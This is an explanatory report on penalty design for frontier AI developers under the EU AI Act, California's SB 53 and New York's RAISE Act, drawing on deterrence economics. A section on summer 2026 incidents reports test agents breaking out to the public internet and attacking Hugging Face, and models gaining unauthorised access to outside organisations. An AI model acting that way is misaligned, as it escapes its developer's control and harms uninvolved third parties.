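# Designing penalties for AI developers that breach safety duties

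## What the duties are, who can be penalised and what a penalty is for

A safety duty, in AI law, is an obligation on a developer to assess, reduce, disclose or report the risks of its models. Three jurisdictions now place such duties on developers of the most capable models, the kind that run ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The European Union does so through its AI Act of 2024, California through a 2025 statute, SB 53, and New York through the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in its amended form in March 2026. A developer that breaches these duties can face a financial penalty. The EU bases its fines on worldwide turnover, while the two states cap the penalty for each violation. In workplace health and safety, an older field, British courts scale criminal fines to the offender's turnover.

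### What developers must do

California's law centres on a safety framework, a document in which a developer explains how it will assess and control severe risks. Large developers must write, publish and follow one, according to the full text of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The framework must cover how the firm decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). It must also cover models used only in-house. The law targets "catastrophic" risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying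 out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, and report any "critical safety incident". It may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its own framework, though a reasonable statement made in good faith is not a breach.

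The duties in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* are nearly a copy of California's. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, traces how this happened. The version that Hochul first signed, in December 2025, required an annual independent audit and prohibited the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended Act dropped both provisions. In both states, developers therefore choose their own thresholds and safeguards, and they break the law if they fail to publish them, misdescribe them or depart from them. A firm whose framework covers every required heading in unambitious terms breaks neither law if it keeps to that framework. Raising the penalty for departing from a framework thus gives developers a stronger reason to promise little in it.

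The EU duty goes further. The main provision, *Article 55* (reproduced online by the Future of Life Institute), applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". Providers are the Act's term for developers that put a model on the market. They must evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and assess and mitigate the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and its hardware against intrusion. Because mitigation is a separate duty, a provider that is candid about risks in its documents can still be in breach if it fails to mitigate them.

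Most large developers rely on a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply, although adherence is not conclusive proof of compliance. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, signatories agree to adopt a safety framework, set criteria for acceptable risk, and use those criteria to decide whether to continue developing a model or release it.

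The EU rules also require providers to answer the regulator. Under *Article 91*, the European Commission can request documents and information from a provider, and it can fine the provider solely for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading reply. SB 53 prohibits false statements but creates no comparable power to demand documents, so California's attorney general has to rely on subpoenas under his general powers.

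### Who can be penalised

All three laws select developers by how much computation they used to train a model. The European Commission presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a threshold now under review. The two states' threshold is ten times higher, and they add a revenue test. To count as a "large frontier developer", a developer and its affiliates must together have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A small laboratory controlled by a very large company therefore counts as large.

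Every frontier developer in California and New York, whatever its size, must report critical safety incidents and must not make false statements about catastrophic risk. Because of the revenue test, only large developers face civil penalties for breaching these duties. A start-up that trained a frontier model and concealed an incident would violate SB 53 but owe no civil penalty under it. In all three jurisdictions the penalty falls on the developer, and none of the provisions singles out its directors or engineers.

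Reporting deadlines and starting dates differ more than the duties do. The EU deadlines below come from the law firm BCLP, and the date when the Commission could begin fining comes from another law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2026).

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
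| Revenue test for the main penalty | None | Over $500 million, with affiliates | Over $500 million, with affiliates |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | Two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
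| Who enforces | European Commission, through its AI Office | Attorney general | Attorney general; an office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Starting date | Duties 2 August 2025, fines 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

### Fines, civil penalties and orders

The word "fine" covers sanctions that differ in who imposes them and what that body has to prove. A regulator imposes an administrative fine itself. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission investigates a provider, decides whether it broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and sets the sum without needing a court's approval first. The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the provider at least 21 days to reply in writing. The Court of Justice of the European Union can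 then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Article 101 doesn't specify a standard of proof. In competition cases, the closest precedent, EU courts expect the Commission to prove an infringement with precise and consistent evidence and give the firm the benefit of the doubt. They would probably expect the same here.

A civil penalty normally requires a lawsuit. The attorney general sues, and a court orders payment if the state shows that the violation more likely than not took place. The money goes to the state, and victims who want compensation have to bring their own claims for damages under other law. New York also uses the term "civil penalty" for what is effectively an administrative fine. Its Department of Financial Services can itself levy a daily penalty, after notice and a hearing, on a developer that has not filed a required statement about its ownership and contacts.

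A criminal fine requires a conviction, for which the prosecution generally has to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. The standard is higher because a conviction carries stigma and can have other consequences, such as exclusion from public contracts. None of the three AI laws makes a breach of these duties a crime.

A court order (an injunction, in American and English usage) tells the firm to do something or to stop doing it, and the firm pays only if it disobeys. A final order usually requires proof to the ordinary civil standard, but an urgent one requires less because a court can lift it later. Under SB 53, for example, an employee who suffers retaliation for raising a safety concern can obtain a temporary order by showing reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred. The Commission can act urgently without going to court. On a prima facie finding of infringement (one that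 holds on first examination), it can keep a model off the market while it investigates. SB 53's penalty clause, by contrast, provides only for monetary penalties.

### What a penalty is for

Legislators and courts give four main reasons for penalising a company: to deter it and others, to take away what it gained from the breach, to express blame, and to prevent another breach. The appropriate sum for the same breach can differ considerably depending on which reason takes priority.

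Suppose a developer's safety framework promises outside tests before every release, but its managers skip the tests for one model because a rival is about to launch. The developer saves $5 million in fees and earns an extra $40 million in profit by releasing a month early. Nobody is harmed. A regulator has a one in four chance of discovering and proving the breach.

If the aim is to remove the gain, the penalty should be $45 million, which puts the firm back where it would have been without the breach. That would not deter another firm in the same position. With a one-in-four chance of having to pay, that firm would weigh a certain gain of $45 million against an expected penalty of only about $11 million. The penalty would have to be $180 million for the expected penalty to equal the gain.

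How much the firm is to blame doesn't depend on either figure. If it missed the tests because of an honest scheduling error, a $180 million penalty looks grossly unfair, although the firm's gain is the same. If an executive cancelled the tests and then told the regulator that they had taken place, a heavy penalty seems right even if the early release earned nothing. Preventing a repeat may not require a penalty. An order to run independent tests before each release might be enough and would cost the firm about $5 million each time, whereas a very large fine might be paid out of its testing budget.

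The AI laws do not rank these aims. Article 101 requires fines to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" and requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. SB 53 ties the amount to the severity of the violation and names no other factor. Neither text mentions the developer's gain, from which two of the four calculations in the example start.

### What the developers earn and what they could pay

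The firms differ greatly in size. The smallest that counts as a large frontier developer takes in just over $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day, so the $1 million that California allows per violation is less than one day's revenue. Alphabet, the parent of Google, reported revenue of about $403 billion for 2025, which is more than $1 million every minute and a half, and a profit of more than $130 billion.

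Revenue measures how much business a firm does. Legislators like it partly because it is fairly hard to manipulate, but it ignores costs. Profit includes them, but a fine set as a share of profit would be zero for a developer that made a loss, however large its sales. Profit also depends on what accountants include. A company may have to record a charge when the value of its convertible notes (debt that holders can exchange for shares) changes, even though it has paid out no cash. An "adjusted" loss leaves out costs that the company considers unrepresentative.

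A developer's ability to pay a fine depends on its cash, which can move independently of revenue and profit. A loss-making developer can pay a large sum if investors keep supplying money, and a profitable one can be short of cash if it has just spent heavily on data centres. Money already committed to future computing contracts is also unavailable to pay a fine. And if a developer's revenue has tripled in a year, a penalty based on last year's accounts will be sized for a much smaller firm.

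### The incidents of summer 2026

Two episodes have made these questions practical. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, when they reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged two of its models were responsible, one of them unreleased. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part.

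California's attorney general has since sued, and he takes a harsher view. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over roughly two and a half days, that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, and that the company has admitted losing control of agents in testing more than 80 times. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. If they are true, OpenAI's blame depends on whether it was negligent, since nobody suggests that it wanted the attack to happen.

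The news led Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its test runs. It found three cases, the earliest in April, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during cybersecurity exercises (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). Two of the three organisations said they had not noticed, so without Anthropic's review those two cases might well have stayed unknown, and the chance of any penalty would have been close to zero.

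Neither episode clearly falls under the duties. Most of the definition of a critical safety incident in California's SB 53 requires death, bodily injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and the published accounts mention none of these. The remaining part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A case under SB 53 might be easier to bring if the developer departed from its framework or made misleading statements about it.

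In Europe, the dispute is over whether the AI Act covers testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research or development before they reach the market. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers therefore conclude that the tests lie outside the Act. But Article 55 expressly covers risks that stem from a model's "development". The AI Office found the documents that both companies had volunteered insufficient and sent them formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report that Constantin cites. Timing is another obstacle to fines. The EU duties already applied when the incidents took place, but the Commission gained its power to fine only on 2 August 2026, days after Anthropic's disclosure.

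## Working out how large a penalty must be to deter

The usual theory of how large a penalty should be comes from economics, and assumes that offenders weigh what they will gain from a breach against what they are likely to lose. Gary Becker set this out in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In his model, people commit an offence if they expect to do better from it than from any other use of their time and resources, so the number of offences falls when either the chance of conviction or the punishment rises. Becker noted that a state could cut offences almost at will by making conviction nearly certain and the punishment larger than the gain. He did not recommend this, because police, courts and prisons cost money. He wanted to minimise the total loss to society, which he defined as the sum of the net damage from offences, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the cost of punishing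 them. Fines do well on this test because they transfer money and use up very little of it.

### The gain rule and the harm rule

Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, reduce the offender's choice to a single comparison. Let G be the firm's gain from a breach, F the penalty, and p the probability that the firm has to pay it. The expected penalty is p × F. A firm that is risk neutral, meaning that it cares only about average outcomes, commits the breach if G is greater than p × F. To remove the incentive, a legislator therefore needs p × F to exceed G, and dividing by p gives the gain rule:

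F > G / p

A legislator may instead want the firm to bear the harm that its breach causes. Let H be the expected harm, which is the size of the harm multiplied by the probability that the breach brings it about. Setting p × F equal to H gives the harm rule:

F = H / p

Jeremy Bentham proposed a version of the harm rule in 1789. Both rules deter a breach that does more harm than it gains the firm, but they differ when the gain is larger. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a firm that can either discharge a pollutant or pay to take it to a disposal site. If transport costs more than the harm the pollution would do, the harm rule lets the firm pollute and pay the penalty, while the gain rule would stop it from polluting. In their model, polluting is the right outcome in this case because the savings on transport exceed the harm.

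The harm rule thus suits conduct whose benefits sometimes outweigh its harm, and the gain rule suits conduct that legislators want to prevent in every case, such as lying to a regulator about a dangerous model. Polinsky and Shavell accept that the law should deter more, perhaps completely, if an offender's gain should not count as a benefit to society. Much of what an AI developer gains by releasing a model early may be business taken from rivals, so society gains less than the developer does. A penalty under the harm rule would then fail to deter some breaches that do more harm than good.

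However, the gain rule can fail to deter if a court underestimates the gain even slightly, as Polinsky and Shavell show in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim* (1993). Suppose that an act brings in $1,000 and a court estimates the gain at $950. A penalty equal to that estimate leaves the offender $50 better off, whether the harm is $2,000 or $200,000. A penalty based on the harm would still deter, even if the court's estimate of the harm was far off. In the paper's numerical example, gains and harms vary between $1 and $100 across a million people. When a court can misjudge each by up to $1, gain-based penalties lose 32 percent of the achievable social benefit, while harm-based penalties lose less than 1 percent. Raising the possible error on harm to $25 increases the loss under harm-based penalties to only 4 percent.

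That result carries over to AI only in part. An estimate of catastrophic harm could be wrong by a factor of 100, far more than any error in the example. Underestimates of gain are also easy to guard against, since a penalty based on twice the estimated gain still works if the true gain is up to double the estimate. For a duty that legislators want developers to obey without exception, it seems safest to calculate one penalty from harm and another from gain, and use the higher.

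### A skipped evaluation

The following case is illustrative, like the earlier one of the skipped outside tests, but here the breach also adds a risk of harm. A developer skips an evaluation that it had promised, releases the model 30 days early and gains $100 million. The added risk is a 1 percent chance of $10 billion in harm, so the expected harm is also $100 million. The chance of a sanction is 25 percent. Both rules give $100 million divided by 0.25, or $400 million. (At exactly that figure the developer would be indifferent, so the penalty has to be slightly higher to deter.)

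The two rules give the same penalty here only because the example sets the gain equal to the expected harm. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Gain | Expected harm | Chance of sanction | Gain rule | Harm rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $100 million | 25% | $400 million | $400 million |
| Sanction more likely | $100 million | $100 million | 50% | $200 million | $200 million |
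| Sanction unlikely | $100 million | $100 million | 5% | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Larger gain | $300 million | $100 million | 25% | $1.2 billion | $400 million |
| Smaller gain | $20 million | $100 million | 25% | $80 million | $400 million |
| Harm less likely (0.1%) | $100 million | $10 million | 25% | $400 million | $40 million |

The chance of a sanction affects both columns equally, and it is the only quantity in the table that a government can change by hiring investigators. Becker's model implies that hiring few investigators and raising the penalty is cheaper. Polinsky and Shavell show that in the simplest version of the theory, the best fine equals the offender's entire wealth, with a correspondingly low chance of detection. They don't treat this as practical advice, partly because a smaller fine is enough to deter offenders who dislike risk, and because the public may think a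 huge fine for a minor breach unfair.

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, wrongful penalties weaken deterrence just as missed offenders do. If regulators sometimes penalise developers that have complied, complying does less to reduce a developer's risk of a penalty. Suppose a developer that runs the evaluation still has a 5 percent chance of a wrongful $400 million penalty. Skipping the evaluation then raises its chance of paying by only 20 percentage points, from 5 to 25 percent, and the penalty needed to offset the gain from skipping rises to $500 million.

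### Whether revenue should matter

Neither formula contains the firm's revenue, so two developers that stand to gain the same $100 million from a breach, with the same chance of a sanction, would take the same $400 million penalty to deter. That would be about 80 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest firm that counts as a large frontier developer, and about 0.1 percent for Alphabet. Becker wrote that the best fine depends on harm and enforcement costs, and "not at all on the economic positions of offenders". He cited Bentham for the opposite view, that a fine should be a set share of the offender's fortune. American lawyers have had the same argument over punitive damages, which courts award to victims on top of compensation in order to punish and deter. Abraham and Jeffries (1989), in *Punitive Damages and the Rule of Law*, hold that a defendant's wealth has no bearing on deterrence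 and is an improper basis for retribution, and that juries should not hear evidence of it.

The best argument for scaling fines to revenue is that a regulator can look up a firm's revenue but has to guess how much it gained from a breach. If larger firms gain more from the same breach, revenue can be used to estimate the gain. Suppose that early releases typically earn developers 0.5 percent of annual revenue. With a 25 percent chance of a sanction, the fine would have to exceed 2 percent of revenue to deter them. But revenue can greatly overstate or understate the gain. Two percent of Alphabet's revenue is about $8 billion, 20 times what the example requires, because most of its revenue comes from advertising. For a young developer with revenue of $600 million, 2 percent is $12 million, even though it may gain more from an early release than Alphabet does.

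Another argument is that managers may ignore a penalty unless it is large relative to the firm. Smaller penalties would then have no effect. The formulas assume that a firm weighs $400 million the same way whatever its size, but the board of a very large company may never discuss a sum that the company earns in a morning. Polinsky and Shavell accept that behaviour depends on the probability and the penalty as offenders perceive them. The argument is plausible, but it depends on how companies make decisions, which cannot be determined from theory. If managers do ignore small sums, a less expensive remedy would be to make a named executive answer for the breach.

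The case for equal impact is stronger for people than for companies. A $1,000 fine hurts a poor person more than a rich one. A company's loss falls on its shareholders, who may be rich or poor, and a large company can have many small investors. Small companies do, however, face a greater danger of ruin. A small developer that a $400 million penalty would bankrupt may be so averse to that risk that a lower penalty would deter it. This justifies charging small firms less than the formula gives, but not charging large firms more.

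Those who stress blame say that a trivial penalty fails to condemn a serious wrong. Diamond's *Integrating Punishment and Efficiency Concerns in Punitive Damages for Reckless Disregard* (1997) builds a desire for retribution into an economic model. If the defendant's decision already reflected every cost to society, any punitive damages reduce efficiency. If the defendant bore less than the full cost, punitive damages may serve both retribution and efficiency. Polinsky and Shavell add that people ignore the chance of detection when they judge what sum is fair, so a penalty large enough to deter a breach that regulators seldom discover may seem excessive. They also doubt that fining a company satisfies the demand for blame, since shareholders and customers bear much of the cost and the people responsible may bear little.

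Together, these arguments support a limited role for revenue. A penalty cap can reasonably rise with revenue, because a firm's size gives some indication of the largest gain it could make. Within the cap, the penalty for a particular breach should still start from the gain, the harm and the chance of a sanction.

### When the harm exceeds what the firm owns

The formulas do not work if the firm cannot pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyses injurers whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause. An injurer with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because it loses everything in either case. He gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets considering a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The utility may build the plant when it should not, and then spend too little on running it safely. A firm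 can also make the problem worse on purpose by pledging its assets to secured lenders or paying its cash out to shareholders.

How much a developer's limited assets weaken deterrence depends on the legal rule. Suppose a developer has $4 billion in assets and its model could cause $10 billion in harm. A $50 million evaluation would cut the chance of that harm from 1.5 percent to 0.5 percent. This would save society $100 million on average, so the developer ought to run it. Under strict liability, an injurer pays however careful it was. The evaluation would then reduce the developer's expected payment by only 1 percent of $4 billion, or $40 million, so the developer would skip it. Under a negligence rule, the developer pays only if it was careless. Skipping the evaluation would expose it to an expected loss of 1.5 percent of $4 billion, or $60 million, and running the evaluation would remove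 that exposure, so the developer would run it. This is why Shavell finds the problem less severe under negligence. Safety duties resemble negligence here because a developer that complies owes nothing. With assets below about $3.3 billion, though, this developer would skip the evaluation under either rule.

A penalty for the breach itself, imposed before any harm occurs, can be much smaller than a penalty for the harm. Polinsky and Shavell illustrate this with a firm that stores chemicals in a substandard tank, which has a 10 percent chance of rupturing and doing $10 million of damage. If sanctions are certain, a $1 million penalty for using the tank deters as well as a $10 million penalty for a rupture, and the firm is more likely to be able to pay it. In the example of the skipped evaluation, a $400 million penalty for the breach would deter as well as a $10 billion penalty for the harm,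 even if the penalty for the harm were certain to follow. The drawback is that a regulator acting early has to estimate how much risk the breach added, whereas after an accident it can measure the damage.

Shavell considers other remedies, but each has limits. Compulsory insurance makes a firm pay for the expected harm through its premiums, but it encourages carelessness if insurers can't observe how careful the firm is. A minimum-assets rule shuts out firms that can pay for the expected harm but not the worst case. Making a parent company liable helps if the parent has money and controls the subsidiary. Criminal liability can deter people who have nothing more to lose financially, but prison is costly to society.

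### Weil's proposal for uninsurable risk

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has applied this reasoning to AI through tort law, under which victims of a wrong sue for damages. In an essay for Noema, he considers an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt its developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy. Beyond that point, the developer has no financial reason to care how much larger the harm could be. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes like this, for which compensation would not be feasible. He proposes that courts "pull forward" the missing liability. When a system causes a smaller harm that its developer can pay for, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that the developer risked.

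Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, so the expected harm is $100 million. The release also has a 5 percent chance of causing a lesser incident that does $10 million of damage. If the court adds $2 billion in punitive damages to the $10 million, the developer expects to pay an extra 5 percent of $2 billion, or $100 million. This equals the expected harm from the catastrophe, which the developer could never pay for after the event. The proposal extends a principle from Polinsky and Shavell (1998), who argue in *Punitive Damages* that, to deter harm, courts should ordinarily award such damages only if the injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. Weil applies it to developers who would escape liability through bankruptcy rather than, as is usual, by not being caught.

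The scheme works only if a court can put a number on a catastrophe that has never happened and the developer can pay the $2 billion. It also collects nothing if no lesser incident comes first. Weil concedes, in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, that developers might learn to prevent the small incidents that serve as warnings without doing much about the catastrophic risk. He would therefore give heavy weight to how much precautions against the lesser harm also reduce the catastrophic risk. A leak of customer records would then attract little extra penalty, while a model that escaped its developer's control and did modest damage could attract a great deal.

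Weil's critics object more to the central role he gives tort law than to his arithmetic. He wrote *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) in reply to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. By February 2026, his framework also included insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College's announcement of a talk (2026). A regulator could use his central idea without relying on private lawsuits, by basing the penalty for a near miss on the harm it could have caused.

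### Keeping worse breaches costlier

A penalty can also influence which breach a firm commits. If every breach carries the same penalty, a developer that has decided to commit one has no financial reason to choose the least harmful one. Economists use the term "marginal deterrence" for the incentive to choose a less harmful breach, and Polinsky and Shavell trace the term to the economist George Stigler's *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970).

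The harm rule automatically gives developers an incentive to choose the less harmful breach, and the gain rule doesn't. Suppose the developer in the example can gain the same $100 million either by skipping one evaluation or by releasing the model with no safeguards, which adds a 5 percent chance of the $10 billion harm. The gain rule sets a penalty of $400 million for either breach, while the harm rule sets $400 million for the skipped evaluation and $2 billion for the missing safeguards. A cap of $400 million or less would erase that difference. Lowering the penalty for the skipped evaluation would restore it, but more developers would then skip evaluations. Polinsky and Shavell find that some reduction can still be worthwhile if it leads enough offenders to choose the less harmful act. Investigating the worse breach harder avoids this trade-off by raising the chance of a sanction.

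### Delay between breach and payment

The calculations so far assume that the firm pays at once. In practice an investigation and an appeal can take years, and meanwhile the developer has the use of the money. If it can earn a return of r a year, and t years pass before payment, the gain rule becomes:

F > G × (1 + r)^t / p

If the firm can earn 15 percent a year and pays the penalty five years after the breach, the penalty needed to deter it in the example rises from $400 million to about $805 million. Charging interest from the date of the breach corrects for the delay, provided the rate is close to what the firm could earn. Delay also makes a penalty less noticeable to a fast-growing developer, since the same sum will be a smaller share of its business when it falls due.

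### How the estimate goes wrong

The chance of a sanction is probably the least certain input. Regulators know how many breaches they have proved, but not how many they have missed. If a developer gains $100 million from a breach and the regulator assumes a 25 percent chance of a sanction, it will set the penalty at $400 million. If the true chance is 10 percent, the penalty should have been $1 billion, and the breach leaves the developer $60 million better off on average. Records of past cases will help little while the AI laws are new. The developer's behaviour depends on its own estimate, which may differ from both figures.

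Gains in market position are hard to measure. A month's lead may bring in few extra sales but win customers who stay for years, or persuade investors to value the company more highly. If a developer is worth $500 billion and an early release raises that by 0.1 percent, its owners gain $500 million. A regulator who counted only $100 million in extra sales would set the penalty at $400 million instead of the $2 billion the gain rule requires. Polinsky and Shavell warn about this error, and it is likely to be common in a race between developers.

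The formulas also treat the firm as one person, but the managers who decide on a breach may have left before the firm is penalised. An executive who receives a bonus for an early launch and leaves two years later loses nothing from a fine in the fifth year, however large. Firms can cut pay or dismiss people, but they have little power over someone who has already left, and few employees could repay $400 million. In *The Optimal Level of Corporate Liability* (1997), Shavell finds that when firms can penalise their employees only to a limited extent, the best penalty for the firm may be above or below the harm. Raising the corporate penalty is therefore not a reliable solution. Polinsky and Shavell suggest that in such cases the threat of personal criminal liability may control employees better, even if the firm could pay for all the harm.

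## Turnover-based fines: the EU AI Act

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission may fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for any provider with turnover above €500 million. For Alphabet, 3 percent of 2025 revenue is about $12 billion.

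The ceiling also limits what a fine can deter. If the chance of a sanction is 25 percent, the maximum fine of 3 percent of turnover has an expected value of 0.75 percent, and a provider that gains more than that from a breach can expect to profit. In the earlier example, a developer gained $100 million by skipping an evaluation, and deterring it required a $400 million penalty. The ceiling reaches that amount only for firms with revenue above about $13.3 billion. For a young developer with revenue of $600 million, the ceiling is $18 million.

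In competition cases, the "preceding" year, whose turnover sets the maximum fine, is the one before the Commission's decision, however long ago the breach took place. If the same reading applies under the AI Act, a provider's maximum fine would rise from €150 million to €600 million if its turnover grew from €5 billion to €20 billion during an investigation.

### Grounds, fault and the factors that set the sum

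The European Commission can fine a provider on four grounds: infringing the Act's rules, failing to answer a request for information properly, failing to carry out a measure the Commission has requested (such as reducing a risk), and refusing access to a model for evaluation. For an evaluation, the Commission may ask for the model's weights and source code and for every level of access that the provider's own employees have, under Implementing Regulation 2026/1755. It may also require the provider to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did.

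The same ceiling applies to all four grounds. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1 percent of turnover or €7.5 million for withholding information or access, but the official text of Article 101 contains no such tier. A lower tier would give providers a reason to hide serious breaches. A firm with €20 billion in turnover would risk a fine of up to €200 million for withholding evidence of a breach, but up to €600 million if it handed the evidence over.

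The Commission must also find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The Court of Justice interpreted the same words in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a case about data protection fines. It held that a company is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement, and that the regulator need not show that management took part in the conduct or knew about it. If the same test applies under the AI Act, a developer could not avoid a fine by proving that its executives did not know a team had skipped an evaluation.

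Accidents are harder to judge, because negligence depends on what the developer could have foreseen. 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary on a Chinese business news site, reports that security experts who investigated the Hugging Face attack found that OpenAI's team had noticed abnormal communications during testing in May but let training continue. If that is right, the Commission could prove negligence much more easily than if the attack had come without warning.

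When setting a fine under Article 101, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and the provider's commitments, including those under the Code of Practice. The article does not mention the number of people affected, the provider's gain or the chance that the breach would have gone unnoticed.

On appeal, EU judges can replace the Commission's figure with their own, as they have done in competition cases. In 2018 the Commission fined Google €4.34 billion for restrictions Google had placed on makers of Android phones. In 2022 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, upheld most of the decision but reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. Since the Court may also increase a fine, an appeal carries some risk for the provider.

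### The other scale, in Article 99

Most of the Act's other duties fall under Article 99, which Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces in its current form. Article 99 covers AI systems, which are products such as recruitment tools and chatbots, rather than the models inside them. National authorities usually enforce it. The maximum fine is 7 percent of worldwide turnover or €35 million for prohibited practices, 3 percent or €15 million for most other breaches, and 1 percent or €7.5 million for giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Christoph's figure for withheld information matches this last tier.

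The prohibited practices include systems that manipulate people in harmful ways or score them unfairly. The maximum fine for a company that sells such a system is more than twice the maximum for a developer that ignores the risk of its model helping someone to build a biological weapon. The harm rule would not produce that ranking. Prohibited practices are wrong in themselves and fairly easy to recognise, whereas a developer can misjudge a model's risks in good faith. This difference might justify the developer's lower maximum, but the Commission could instead allow for good faith when it sets the fine, without lowering the maximum for the worst cases.

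The two articles also treat small firms differently. Under Article 99, a small or medium-sized firm faces the lower of the two limits. A start-up with €10 million in turnover could pay at most €300,000 for most breaches. Article 101 has no such exception. If the same start-up provided a general-purpose model, its maximum fine would be €15 million, 50 times as much, and only the requirement that fines be proportionate could keep the actual fine lower.

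Article 99 lists ten factors for setting the fine, including the financial benefit gained, the firm's turnover and market share, its cooperation, and whether it reported its own breach. These factors match the economic theory much more closely than the three in Article 101.

A large developer can fall under both articles. A 2026 amendment, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75c*, applies Article 99's tiers and factors to AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly. These include systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. So the AI Office would consider financial gain when fining OpenAI for a breach in ChatGPT, but it has no express instruction to do so for a breach in the underlying model.

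### From opening a case to a decision

Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 sets out the procedure for fines under Article 101. The Commission can request information, evaluate a model and ask for measures before it opens proceedings, so a provider may answer questions for months before a fining case formally begins. If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine after opening proceedings, it closes the case by a decision. It can later reopen the case if, for example, the provider had supplied misleading information or the model's risks have changed significantly.

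A provider that receives preliminary findings has at least 21 days to reply and can ask for more. The reply may not exceed 50 pages, not counting evidence in annexes. Three weeks is a short time to answer a technical case about how a model was tested, but the provider will usually know the facts better than the Commission.

The provider can see the Commission's file only after it receives the preliminary findings. It gets the documents that the findings mention, with other companies' business secrets blacked out. Normally, only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read the full file, and they may not share its contents with the provider. This restriction matters because the field has so few firms, and the evidence against one developer may include a rival's account of its own security. But the accused provider's engineers, who might be best placed to rebut a technical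 claim, can't read all the material behind it.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the breach or, if the breach is continuing or repeated, from the day it ends. Any investigative step, such as a request for information or for access to a model, an invitation to a structured dialogue or the opening of proceedings, starts a new five-year period. The Commission must still impose the fine within ten years of the original starting date, plus any time a court spends reviewing the decision. Suppose a breach ends on 1 March 2027. An information request in February 2031 would move the deadline from March 2032 to February 2036. If the Commission then opened proceedings in January 2036, the new five-year period would run to January 2041, but the ten-year limit would set the deadline at March 2037.

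Long deadlines make it harder to escape a fine by hiding a breach, but they also allow long delays. At a return of 15 percent a year, a penalty imposed after ten years would have to be about $1.6 billion to deter as well as the immediate $400 million penalty in the example. The regulation does not provide for interest from the date of the breach. Once a decision is final, the Commission has five years to collect the money, and steps to enforce payment restart that period too.

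### Two methods for reaching a sum

A provider can calculate its maximum fine from the 3 percent ceiling, but not its likely fine. The Commission has published no method for setting a fine under Article 101 based on the nature, gravity and duration of a breach, and Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 deals only with procedure. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft that the Commission put out for consultation in October 2026. That draft also deals only with procedure, covering access to evidence, business secrets and time limits in cases about AI systems.

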